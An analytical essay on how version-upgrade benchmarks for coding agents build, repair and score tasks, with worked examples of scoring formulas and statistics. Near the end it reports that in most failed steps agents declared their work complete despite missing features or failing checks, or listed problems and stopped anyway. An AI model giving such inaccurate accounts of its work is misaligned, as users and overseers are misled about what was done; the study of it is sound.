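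How much an unfair test matters also depends on the scoring. In *SWE-CHAIN*, it only slightly lowers the share of tests passed. In RoadmapBench, it makes the agent fail one part of a task, so the agent can still earn partial credit but can't resolve the whole task. In SWE-EVO, one unfair test is also enough to fail a correct upgrade, and the main safeguard is Le and colleagues' manual check, so its resolved rate is probably the most vulnerable of the three to unfair tests.

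Unfair tests may have only a modest effect on these scores for now, because agents often fail release-sized tasks in ways that fair tests would also catch, such as breaking the whole package. As agents improve, unfair tests will cause a growing share of the remaining failures, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

For some upgrades, both the instructions and the tests can come from a source that existed before the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues, who warn that mismatches accumulate over a long task, take this approach in their 20 version-upgrade tasks. In one, an agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and upgrades it from version 5.1 to 5.5. The agent gets each version's published specification, and the official Lua test suite checks the result from outside. Expert reviewers also confirm that every tested behaviour is either in the instructions or follows from the source.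 This works well for languages and protocols, but a library like Optuna has no specification independent of its own documentation and code.

Insufficient tests may be a bigger problem for releases, because a long specification has more requirements that tests can miss. The refutation rates above are highest on the benchmarks with the longest tasks, although the agents also differed between benchmarks.

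Checking the passing solutions would be fairly cheap because release-level benchmarks have so few of them. The best model in RoadmapBench resolved 45 tasks. Yao and colleagues' full audit cost about $9 per solution, calculated from the costs they report. Even if a release cost ten times as much to audit, the builders could check all 45 solutions for about $4,000.

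## Reviewing and repairing tasks before use

The audits of SWE-bench found faulty tasks after researchers had published scores on them. Builders can look for the same faults before release, but a failed attempt alone doesn't show whether the agent wrote bad code or the tests checked something the specification left out. RoadmapBench has the most detailed published procedure for telling the two causes apart. Reviewers first read each task, then let agents attempt it and look for the cause of each failure.

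### Reading the task as a newcomer

Reviewers who read a task as newcomers look for more than implementation leakage. Xu and colleagues give them a checklist of 20 items, although the paper numbers only 16. The items fall into five groups:

| Group | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Each part states its goal and limits, and the text makes sense on its own |
| Leakage | Nothing reveals how the maintainers made the change |
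| Information | The public interface is unambiguous, and nothing reveals the scoring, the test names, the project or its version |
| Narrative | The parts form a coherent account of the release, with clear priorities |
| Tests | Results don't vary between runs or machines, tests check only the public interface, and the weights of the parts add up to 1 |

If a task fails any item, a "synthesis agent", apparently a language model that the paper doesn't name, revises the instructions or tests. The reviewers miss some problems. For example, the published Optuna instructions still contain the library's name and a private function.

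A reviewer then compares the instructions with the tests for each part of the upgrade, using four criteria:

- Completeness: the instructions state every behaviour that the tests check.
- Faithfulness: the tests check nothing beyond the instructions.
- Fairness: the tests don't rely on unstated assumptions, such as the exact wording of an error.
- Minimality: reviewers flag tests for removal if they only match text and check no real behaviour.

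As defined, completeness and faithfulness are the same condition, and fairness is a special case of it. All three protect an agent from unstated requirements. None of the four criteria addresses requirements that no test checks, so an agent could skip one and still pass.

Claude Opus 4.7 helps the human reviewers with both checks. A second model would probably find more defects. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested model auditors on 12 defects confirmed by the creators of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific programming tasks, and found that different models were better at finding different kinds of error.

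### Whose fault is a failure?

Agents of three strengths then attempt each task. The trial models were presumably Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5, which are the models in the published results. When an agent fails, an expert reads the test results and the trajectory (the record of everything the agent did) and decides whether the task or the model was at fault. Xu and colleagues sort task faults into four categories and model faults into three.

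To see how the categories differ, take the invented download library again, with its new function `fetch_all`. A hidden test requests three files, the second of which doesn't exist, and expects the other two to arrive. The agent fails this test. The expert might find any of the following:

| What the expert finds | Category | At fault |
|---|---|---|
| The roadmap doesn't say what should happen to the other files, and the agent's code stops at the missing one | Instruction gap | Task |
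| Both files arrive, but the test looks for them in a private temporary folder that the roadmap doesn't mention | Test brittleness | Task |
| The agent's code uses a networking library that the project depends on but the image lacks | Environment issue | Task |
| The test belongs to a different part of the upgrade, so the agent loses credit for the wrong part | Grading error | Task |
| The roadmap states the requirement, but the agent designed `fetch_all` so that all the downloads succeed or fail together | Design failure | Model |
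| The agent's loop should skip a missing file, but a misplaced `return` ends it early | Implementation bug | Model |
| The agent noticed the problem in its own testing but ran out of turns before fixing it | Debugging failure | Model |

Running the reference patch would not reveal the environment issue in this example, because the maintainers' code happens not to need the library.

Some failures are hard to classify. Suppose the roadmap doesn't mention missing files, but an older function in the same library skips them. A strict expert would call this an instruction gap. Another might blame the model for not following the existing convention, as OpenAI's reviewers would have done. The published definitions don't settle such cases.

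To measure how consistently people make this judgment, Xu and colleagues had two annotators independently classify 40 trajectories as task failures or model failures. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If both annotators blamed the task half the time, pₑ would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.83 would mean agreement on about 37 of the 40 trajectories. If both blamed it a fifth of the time, the same kappa would mean agreement on about 38.

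So the annotators probably disagreed two or three times. This is good agreement, but the sample is small, and the margin of error runs from about 0.6 to nearly 1. The annotators were doctoral students and co-authors who helped build and repair the tasks. They may have shared assumptions about what a roadmap makes clear, and people outside the project might have blamed the tasks more often.

Reviewers can also agree closely and still make many mistakes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Two model auditors, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on the main defect in each task with a kappa of 0.80. But the auditing procedure's precision and recall imply that the maintainers repaired only 20 of the 35 tasks it flagged, and repaired eight others that it missed.

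### What the repairs changed

Xu and colleagues repaired 45 of the 115 tasks (39%) after trial runs, although all of them had already been through the checks on paper. The repairs took an average of 3.1 rounds. This is strong evidence that reading a task is not enough to find its problems. When an agent misunderstands a requirement in a reasonable way, reviewers can see an ambiguity that they may have missed because they already knew the intended meaning.

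The table gives results on all 115 tasks before and after the repairs. The models ran in Terminus 2, the scaffold supplied with Harbor. The completion score is the weighted share of parts that a model passes.

| Model | Resolved before | Resolved after | Completion before | Completion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.1% | 30.4% | 0.564 | 0.683 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.4% | 20.4% | 0.475 | 0.511 |
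| Kimi-K2.5 | 6.1% | 7.1% | 0.329 | 0.348 |

After the repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 35 tasks, up from 22, while GLM-5.1 gained about three and Kimi-K2.5 about one. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GLM-5.1 grew from a very small one to ten percentage points. (The final percentages for GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5 don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 115, but they match 23 and 8 out of 113, so results for two tasks may be missing.)

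Some of the gain may be luck. Scores on the 70 unrepaired tasks are identical before and after, so the builders apparently reran only the 45 repaired ones. Those tasks went into repair because an agent had failed them, and agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt at an unchanged task, so rerunning them was more likely to raise the scores than lower them. Rerunning the original versions of the 45 tasks would show how much of the improvement came from the repairs.

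One plausible explanation for the unequal gains is that defects mainly hold back models that can do the rest of the task. If one of a task's five parts contains an impossible demand, a model that can do the other four will resolve the task once the builders remove that demand, but a model that can do only two will still fail.

The other explanation is that the repairs depend on the models in the trial runs. Experts clarify a roadmap where a trial model misread it, and a different model might have misread other parts. Claude Opus 4.6 was apparently the only strong model in the trials, so the repairs may best address its misreadings.

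The completion scores give some support to this second explanation. A model gets credit for each part it passes, so GLM-5.1 should benefit when a repair makes a part possible, even if it fails the rest of the task. But its completion score rose only about 30% as much as Claude Opus 4.6's. Ability alone doesn't easily explain such a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which passes about the same share of parts as GLM-5.1, passed 43% of the hard parts in the main results, while the Claude model in the comparison passed 53%. Still, these are single runs, and the repaired parts may have been unusually difficult.

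Terminal-Bench provides evidence for both explanations. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 tasks and ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. Of the 28 tasks, 19 were hard, and the two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the new version, which fits the idea that weak models gain little from repairs. But overall, stronger agents gained only slightly more than weaker ones. On the fitted line, an agent that scored 40% before the repairs would gain 3.7 points, and one that scored 70% would gain 4.9.

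Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, finished more than seven points above this line and climbed three places. It had served as an auditor, so the repairs might have suited it. However, GPT-5.4 had also been an auditor and finished below the line, so taking part in an audit evidently doesn't guarantee a larger gain.

One way to test the two explanations would be to run a strong model that had no part in the trials, such as GPT-5.4, on the old and new versions of the 45 tasks. If it gained about as much as Claude Opus 4.6, the defects had probably been holding back strong models in general. If it gained much less, the repairs had probably been fitted to the trial models. RoadmapBench reports before-and-after results only for the three models in the table.

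### Wrong solutions that pass

Trial runs lead to repairs only when an agent fails. If a faulty program passes the tests, nobody has a reason to look at the task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its audit of 150 failed attempts by agents that operate ordinary software. The audit could estimate how often a benchmark wrongly recorded a failure, but not how often it wrongly recorded a success.

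Reading agents' successful attempts would also help reviewers find defects. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compared audits based only on the task files with audits that also used agents' trajectories. On most of the benchmarks audited both ways, the audits with trajectories found serious defects in at least as many of the tasks that agents had passed as the file-only audits did.

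Repairs can also introduce this problem. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed fixes for Terminal-Bench only removed the symptom, for example by loosening a text pattern so that more answers matched. RoadmapBench reruns the reference patch after each repair, but this can't detect a test that has become too loose, because a correct program will pass it too. With little extra work, the repaired tests could also be run on the failed attempts that experts have already blamed on the model. If one of those attempts passes, either the expert misjudged it or the repair made the tests too loose.

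### Keeping only tasks that separate models

RoadmapBench keeps a task only if models of different strength get distinguishable scores on it. This rule excludes tasks that every model solves and tasks on which every model scores zero. Such tasks don't help rank models, although they may still represent ordinary maintenance work.

Selecting tasks this way can also create score differences between equally good models. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving any of 100 tasks, the first will succeed where the second fails on about 25 tasks in a single run. If the builders kept only those 25, the first model would score 100% on that run and the second 0%. On new runs of the same tasks, both would score about 50%.

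RoadmapBench's main results avoid the worst of this because they come from new runs on a different scaffold, OpenHands. But the selection still has some effect. If all three trial models score zero on a task that GPT-5.4 could solve, the task doesn't qualify and can't count toward GPT-5.4's score. A task that Claude Opus 4.6 happens to do well on is more likely to qualify.

The size of this effect is hard to judge because Xu and colleagues don't report how many tasks the condition excluded. They describe 115 version pairs at the start of construction and 115 finished tasks. Perhaps the models' scores already differed on every task, or perhaps the first figure includes only the pairs that were kept. The builders may also have adjusted tasks until the scores differed, which would affect the results more than discarding tasks would.

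The condition may not have been necessary. *SWE-CHAIN* doesn't describe any selection by model performance, yet its nine combinations of model and scaffold pass between 20.2% and 60.8% of the upgrade tests. Buchanan and colleagues follow a better rule for repairs. If a repair makes a task easier or harder, they record the change and don't tune the task to restore its earlier pass rate.

### Discarding tasks in SWE-EVO

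Le and colleagues checked SWE-EVO's tasks by hand, so Xu and colleagues are too harsh in describing it as having no explicit check of instructions against tests. However, Le and colleagues don't report how many people reviewed each task, what rules the reviewers followed or how often they agreed.

They also discarded doubtful tasks instead of repairing them. This avoids bad repairs and suits a benchmark that gives agents the maintainers' text unedited, since adding a missing requirement would mean rewriting that text. But it probably favours releases with unusually complete notes and discussions.

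SWE-EVO would benefit from the kind of failure analysis that RoadmapBench uses. In the analysis of difficulty by Le and colleagues, about 64% of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and scaffold. That analysis must leave out some of the published runs, because GLM-4.7 alone solved 19 of the 48 tasks with SWE-agent. Even so, a large share of the tasks go unsolved by most systems. Many of these tasks are large, and agents may not be good enough yet to solve them. Others may include a requirement that nobody could infer from the release note. The builders already have failed attempts at these tasks by many models, so experts could look for cases in which several models failed the same test for the same reason.

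The existing analysis of SWE-EVO failures can't identify such tasks, because the model that classified the failures had no category for a fault in the task. The categories were syntax errors, incorrect code, misread instructions, misuse of tools, loops, giving up early and "other". If a test required something the release note omitted, the model would probably have classified the failure as incorrect code or misread instructions. Some of the failures that Le and colleagues attribute to GPT-5's reading of instructions may therefore have been caused by faults in the tasks.

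### When a scored model helped to write the task

GPT-5.4 wrote the specifications in SWE-CHAIN and also appears in its results. Claude Opus 4.7 helped to review RoadmapBench's tasks and ranks first on its leaderboard. A model may follow text more easily if it wrote or approved it. It may also leave out a detail it assumes while writing a specification, then make the same assumption when solving the task. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote that `makefile` should "fail clearly" without naming the error type, and it may be more likely than other models to choose the right one.

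The rankings rule out a very large advantage. In SWE-CHAIN, GPT-5.4 passed 47.5% of upgrade tests with the Codex scaffold, less than the older GPT-5.3-Codex (51.8%) and well below Claude Opus 4.7 (60.8%). Because Claude Opus 4.7 also leads this benchmark, whose specifications a competitor's model wrote, its first place on RoadmapBench probably doesn't depend on its role in the review.

Models may still have a smaller advantage on tasks they helped write or review. GPT-5.4 scored 3.2 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-CHAIN, but 2.6 points lower on RoadmapBench, where Claude models took part in the review and the trials. Such an advantage would produce this pattern, but the benchmarks also differ in scaffolds, languages and measures. With the OpenCode scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-CHAIN too.

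A proper test would have two models each write specifications for the same upgrades, then have both attempt every version with the same hidden tests. Let s(m, w) be the score of model m on specifications written by model w. The average advantage of models A and B on their own specifications is:

½ [s(A, A) − s(A, B) + s(B, B) − s(B, A)]

Suppose model A scores 50% on its own specifications and 46% on model B's, while B scores 58% on its own and 56% on A's. The average advantage of using their own specifications is then three points. This calculation removes the effects of one model being a better programmer or writing clearer specifications for everyone.

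Neither SWE-CHAIN nor RoadmapBench reports such a test, but researchers have run similar ones in other fields. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts for translation. Each model ranked itself first when the models also judged the translations, but writing the texts improved a model's average rank by only 0.09 to 0.24 of a place when an independent program scored the translations.

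In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions the models had written themselves. Models had an advantage on their own questions, equal to about 10% of the average model's score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. Most of this advantage came from wrong answer keys, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. The wording of the questions added only about 2% in mathematics and less than 1% in language understanding.

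These results are fairly reassuring for SWE-CHAIN, since it uses the maintainers' tests as its answer key. But a model that writes an upgrade specification chooses which details to include as well as how to word them, and neither study measured how the choice of details affects programming.

Running the test on SWE-CHAIN would not cost much, because results already exist for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the specifications that GPT-5.4 wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 would write a second set, and both models would need to attempt only that set. At the published average costs of about $40 and $72 per chain, running both on all 12 chains would cost about $1,340, plus the cost of writing the specifications. Single runs vary, so confirming a difference of a few points would require several repeats.

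## How attempts are scored and what the scores show

After repairing a task, the builder has to decide how much credit to give an incomplete upgrade. The three version-upgrade benchmarks use different rules, and the same attempt can score 0 under one and more than 90% under another.

### One attempt under every rule

The upgrade of the invented download library to version 2.0 might have five parts, each with a weight of 0.2 and four fail-to-pass tests. The project also has 200 pass-to-pass tests. An agent completes four parts but fails all four tests of the fifth, `fetch_all`. It also breaks one old feature, so the library no longer rejects malformed addresses.

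The main measure in SWE-EVO is the resolved rate, the share of tasks in which every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. This attempt doesn't count as resolved. To give credit for partial progress, Le and colleagues add the Fix Rate. If F is the set of fail-to-pass tests in a task and P the set of pass-to-pass tests, then:

- Fix Rate = (number of tests in F that pass) / |F|, if every test in P passes
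- Fix Rate = 0, if any test in P fails

The benchmark's overall Fix Rate is the average over its tasks.

Xu and colleagues score RoadmapBench by parts. Part k has a weight w_k, meant to reflect how complex it is, and a result r_k, which is 1 if all its tests pass and 0 otherwise. The score for a task is:

s = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k

A task counts as resolved if s = 1, and the Completion Score is the average of s over all tasks.

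*SWE-CHAIN* counts individual tests. TP is the number of upgrade-related tests that pass, and FN the number that fail. FP is the number of other tests that passed on the agent's previous code and now fail. The three measures are:

- Resolving = TP / (TP + FN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is high only if both are.

| Measure | Calculation for the invented attempt | Result |
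|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Five tests fail | No |
| Fix Rate | One pass-to-pass test fails | 0 |
| Completion | Four parts of weight 0.2 pass | 0.8 |
| Resolving | 16 / 20 | 80% |
| Precision | 16 / (16 + 1) | 94.1% |
| F1 | 32 / (32 + 1 + 4) | 86.5% |

If the agent had left the address check alone, its Fix Rate would have been 0.8. Le and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that a valid upgrade must not break existing behaviour. The rule is a reasonable standard for shipping software, but it makes a score of 0 hard to interpret, because the agent may have done nothing or may have finished the whole upgrade and broken one test in 200.

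The completion score can also change abruptly. If the four failures had been in four different parts, completion would have dropped from 0.8 to 0.2, even though the agent would have passed the same number of tests.

RoadmapBench apparently doesn't run the old tests separately, and its formula has no term for broken features. The broken address check therefore lowers the completion score only if the builders put its test in one of the five groups. If the test were in the group for a part that otherwise passed, completion would be 0.6.

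Precision in *SWE-CHAIN* compares the number of broken tests with the number of new tests passed. It is easy to confuse with the share of old features that still work, which is 99.5% in the example. Because the comparison is with new tests, precision depends on the size of the upgrade. An agent that passed two new tests and broke one old one would have a precision of only 67%. To reduce this problem, *SWE-CHAIN* adds up the tests from all the upgrades in a chain before calculating the three measures, so an upgrade with 500 new tests counts 50 times as much as one with ten.

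A plain pass rate over all the tests would be much less useful, because an agent that changed nothing would pass 200 of the 220 tests in the example, or 91%. *SWE-CHAIN* also reports "final passing", which describes the health of the code at the end of a chain. GPT-5.5 scores 92.2%, and the average is 86.6%. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the agents' work without knowing how an untouched copy of the first release would score.

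### When one mistake fails everything

In the Falcon 1.3.0 task, one line of GPT-5.4's code created a circular import that kept the whole package from loading, so the completion score was 0 regardless of the quality of the rest of the code.

The same mistake in the download library would make all 20 new tests and all 200 old ones fail. Resolving would fall from 80% to 0, and precision would also fall to 0.

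*SWE-CHAIN* limits such cascades by giving agents a second attempt through its Build+Fix procedure. Agents get this attempt only if errors stop the tests from running, so an agent whose code loads but gives wrong answers does not get one.

For Claude Opus 4.7, the repair changed the resolving score only slightly but raised precision from 67.4% to 80.6%. The model broke roughly one working test for every two upgrade tests it passed before the repair, and one for every four afterwards. GPT-5.5 had the best precision before repair, at 72.0%, so Claude Opus 4.7's very small lead in final precision depends on the second attempt.

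The first-attempt scores may also be higher than in a benchmark with no repairs. The published running times suggest that both scores come from the same runs, with the repair time added. If so, each new upgrade starts from code that the agent has already repaired, and an early import error can't make all the later upgrades fail.

Whether an agent deserves a second chance depends on the mistake. If it guessed a name that the specification left out, the repair corrects a fault in the task. The Falcon error is different, because the agent could run commands and would have seen the error if it had imported the package. A developer who submitted that code would have to fix it, but few reviewers would conclude that the developer couldn't write the rest of the upgrade. Reporting both scores, as *SWE-CHAIN* does, seems best.

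### Building on the agent's own code

In a chain of upgrades, mistakes can also spread from one release to the next. The *SWE-CHAIN* agents keep one workspace for the whole chain but start a new session for every upgrade. They return to their code without access to their earlier conversations or the old specifications, which the builders move out of reach.

Zeng and colleagues also make agents continue from their own code. Agents passed 70.2% of steps after passing the previous one, but only 14.1% after failing it. Faulty code from the earlier step could explain this, but so could differences between tasks, since a task that is hard for a model at one step is often hard at the next. The tests add to the effect because most steps also check earlier behaviour, so a feature that the agent never finished can make it fail several steps in a row.

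Researchers can separate these explanations by giving the same agent the same step twice, once on its own code and once on correct code. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that did something like this. In ChainSWE, which has 304 bugs in 100 chains, agents fixed an average of 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own. Of the 663 later failures in sequential runs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems had fixed from correct code. The systems would have failed to fix some of those bugs on a second try anyway, but chance alone seems unlikely to explain the 22-point drop.

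The other study, SWE-Milestone, reports that one system scored 93.2% on scikit-learn milestones attempted separately and 21.1% when it had to carry its code forward from one milestone to the next. So mistakes in earlier code can evidently lower later scores a lot.

*SWE-CHAIN* has no such comparison, so its scores can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the agents' earlier code. Starting each of the 155 upgrades from the maintainers' release would provide one. If separate upgrades cost about as much as chained ones, testing Claude Opus 4.7 on all of them would cost around $1,800.

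### The results so far

The newest results come from Zeng and colleagues, who tested nine models on their 20 version-upgrade tasks in November 2026. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed every step in seven of its 80 attempts (8.8%). Together, the nine models succeeded in 21 of 720 attempts (2.9%), and 16 of the tasks were never solved.

In these tasks, as in the Lua example, the agent has to write the program before upgrading it. In the PHP task, the reference solution for the first step is about 37,000 lines of C. The agent also has to pass every later step, and each task has at least five. The 8.8% therefore can't be used to predict how Claude Opus 5.5 would do on RoadmapBench.

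| Benchmark and date of results | What counts as success | Best result | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version-upgrade tasks of Zeng and colleagues, November 2026 | Every step of a task passes | Claude Opus 5.5, 8.8% | Five models, 1.3% |
| RoadmapBench, by Xu and colleagues, May 2026 | Every part of an upgrade passes | Claude Opus 4.7, 39.1% | Seed-2.0-Pro, 5.2% |
| *SWE-CHAIN*, May 2026 | Each upgrade-related test counts separately | Claude Opus 4.7, 60.8% | MiniMax-M2.7-HS, 20.2% |
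| SWE-EVO, by Le and colleagues, revised 2026 | Every test passes | GPT-5.4, 25.0%, as stated in the text | GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, 2.1% (with OpenHands) |

The 60.8% in *SWE-CHAIN* is a share of tests, and an agent can reach it without completing a single upgrade, so it doesn't mean that the upgrades are easier than RoadmapBench's. The average over all nine combinations of model and scaffold was 44.8%. Averages by package ranged from 68.5% on the easiest chain to 23.3% on the hardest, with PyJWT and Jinja2 among the easier packages and conan and xarray among the harder ones.

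The models in the last three rows are several versions behind the current ones. On Cuadron and Gupta's chains of smaller requests, Claude Opus 5.5 completed far more than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Current models would probably resolve well over 39.1% of RoadmapBench too, so that figure shouldn't be taken as the limit of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

The gap between partial and complete success may last longer. In RoadmapBench, Claude Opus 4.7 had a Completion Score of 0.692 but resolved only 39.1% of the tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports a similar gap for newer models on 77 command-line tasks, which are not version upgrades. GPT-6 Astra earned at least 95% of the available credit on 37 of the 77 (48.1%). On the 30 tasks that involve reconstruction, it earned 93% of the credit on average but reached 95% on only 24.

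Two models can also have similar partial scores but very different resolved rates. In RoadmapBench, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had Completion Scores of 0.497 and 0.486, but GPT-5.4 resolved 34 tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 21. GPT-5.4's successes were evidently concentrated in fewer tasks. Somebody who wants finished upgrades would therefore prefer GPT-5.4, though the two might be about equally useful to somebody who plans to complete the work by hand.

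### How strong and weak models fail

The types of failure in RoadmapBench also change with the strength of the model. Only 4% of Claude Opus 4.7's failed parts were due to code that would not build or load, compared with 41% for Seed-2.0-Pro, while 55% were due to code that ran but behaved incorrectly. GPT-5.4 was unusual for a strong model because 36% of its failed parts were missing. In another 9%, it gave up, often after exploring the code at length without writing any.

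Xu and colleagues checked 50 of the labels that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had assigned, and experts agreed with 88% of them. That agreement is good enough for comparing broad categories, but not for drawing firm conclusions from differences of a few points.

Agents rarely failed because they ran out of time. RoadmapBench allows two hours per task, and only 0.5% of the failed parts failed because an agent reached a limit. Zeng and colleagues gave their agents two to four hours per step, and just 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the deadline. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no failing check or missing feature. In another 26%, it listed specific problems and stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left.

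Many of these agents had stopped once their own tests passed. Passing those tests is weak evidence that a program is correct, because an agent that misreads a specification will usually repeat the misreading in its tests. In a web page layout task, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but miscalculated the size of certain floating boxes. Only two public tests covered such boxes, compared with 22 hidden tests. Successful agents more often checked their program against something independent. In a task on the encryption protocol TLS, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 built an existing conformance test suite and fixed the bugs it revealed.

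### Two problems in the SWE-EVO results

Le and colleagues call GPT-5.4 the best model on SWE-EVO, which is true only of its average over two scaffolds. In their main table, it resolves 25% of the tasks in both SWE-agent and OpenHands. GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 do better in SWE-agent, at 39.58% and 37.50%, but resolve only 4.17% and 8.33% in OpenHands.

A difference of 17 tasks out of 48 for GLM-4.7 is too large to be due to chance. Le and colleagues attribute it to the models' sensitivity to the scaffold. The older GLM-4.5 resolved 16.67% in both scaffolds, so something may have gone wrong when its successors ran in OpenHands. Yet nearly all the patches they produced there could be applied to the code. Their SWE-agent results also need checking, since they are at least 12 percentage points above every other model's. Until someone examines the logs, neither 25% nor 39.58% is a reliable figure for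 the best performance on SWE-EVO.

The second problem is in the breakdown of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass rates for 11 models. Le and colleagues observe that models with higher pass-to-pass rates tend to have lower fail-to-pass rates, and suggest that agents may forget old behaviour while working on new features. But the two rates add up to exactly 100% for four of the 11 models in OpenHands, and to about 96% or 98% for every model in SWE-agent. Rates measured separately would not add up this way. The figures look like shares of a single total, in which case one must fall when the other rises, and the apparent trade-off is not evidence about the agents.

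### How much of a difference is chance?

Because SWE-EVO has only 48 tasks, Le and colleagues report Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion. If an agent resolves a share p of n tasks, the 95% interval is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The formula gives a range of 14.9% to 38.8% for 12 tasks out of 48 (25%), and 27.0% to 53.7% for GLM-4.7's 19 out of 48. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the tasks as independent and more than half come from one project, dvc.

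RoadmapBench has more tasks, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.7's score of 39.1% still runs from about 31% to 48%. The intervals for individual subjects are much wider. Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 64.3% of the user-interface tasks, its best subject, but there are only 14 of them, so the interval runs from 39% to 84%.

Two models that attempt the same tasks are better compared by counting the tasks that only one of them solved than by using these intervals. Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 45 RoadmapBench tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 37. If the newer model solved everything the older one did plus eight more, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since two equally good models would split eight such tasks this unevenly less than 1% of the time. If instead the newer model alone solved 20 tasks and the older one alone solved 12, equally good models would show a gap at least this large about one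 time in five. Builders should publish results task by task so that readers can tell which case applies.

Running each model several times would also help. RoadmapBench's results come from one attempt per task, and *SWE-CHAIN* ran each combination once. Zeng and colleagues ran four attempts at each of their 69 tasks, including those outside the version-upgrade group, and their results show how incomplete a picture of performance one attempt can give.

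| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon solved 19 tasks at least once, but succeeded in 28 of its 76 attempts at those tasks (37%). Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17 tasks at least once and succeeded in 49 of its 68 attempts at them (72%). Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice for a user who will try each task once, while Gemini 4 Argon may be better for a user who can try four times and recognise the right answer.

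Even with four attempts, the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 18.5% has a 95% interval of 11.6% to 25.7%. Zeng and colleagues estimated these margins by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new samples from the set of tasks and recalculating the score for each.

### The scaffold is part of the result

Eleven of the RoadmapBench models ran in two scaffolds, OpenHands and Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had a difference of only one resolved task between the scaffolds, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro resolved 21 tasks in OpenHands and 12 in Terminus 2. Xu and colleagues conclude that the choice of scaffold has little effect on top models. That may be right, but the only two top models they ran in both scaffolds come from the same company.

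They also write that only GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus did better in Terminus 2. In their table, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-397B did too, but by only one task each, which is probably due to chance.

In *SWE-CHAIN*, GPT-5.4 passed 47.5% of upgrade tests in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and 43.4% in OpenCode. Its precision differed more, at 72.2% in Codex and 63.8% in OpenCode. The scaffold may therefore affect both how many new features an agent completes and how well it preserves old ones.

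Scaffolds also change from week to week. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed model in 35 successive releases of the scaffold Qwen Code, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks solved did not improve by a statistically significant amount, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). With only 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed a small improvement, but it should have detected a steady and substantial one over 35 releases.

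Builders should therefore keep the scaffold's version fixed and report it exactly. Claude Code went from version 2.1.113 to 2.1.126 during the *SWE-CHAIN* experiments, which took less than three weeks. The change probably made little difference to the scores, but nobody can check this from the published results.

### Do longer tasks make each part harder?

Agents resolve fewer tasks as upgrades get larger. In RoadmapBench, the Claude model in the comparison resolved 48% of the upgrades that touch the fewest files and 19% of those that touch the most. Gemini-3.1-Pro's rate fell further, from 43% to 8%. The kind of work also matters. On average, models passed 64% of the parts that fix a bug but only 36% of those that create a new component. Large upgrades may contain more new components, which could explain some of the effect of size.

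Agents would fail more often on longer tasks even if no individual part became harder. In an example from Peng and colleagues, an agent with an 80% chance of making each of four independent repairs should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, something about the longer task has made the agent perform worse. Earlier edits may have damaged the code, for example, or the agent may have lost track of the goal.

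Peng and colleagues propose to measure this difference with a "horizon residual". Let q_i be the agent's chance of passing stage i when it starts from a correct state with all earlier stages complete. Then:

- P_expected = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n
- Horizon residual = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

In the example, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41. A value near 0 would mean the agent did as well on the long task as its results on short ones predict. A positive value means it did worse than predicted, but doesn't identify the cause.

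None of the three version-upgrade benchmarks provides the numbers for this calculation, and using the overall pass rate for parts instead can mislead. Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 70% of the parts in RoadmapBench. If a typical task had five independent parts, it should have resolved only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the tasks. It resolved 39%, which could be misread as evidence that it does better on long tasks than on short ones.

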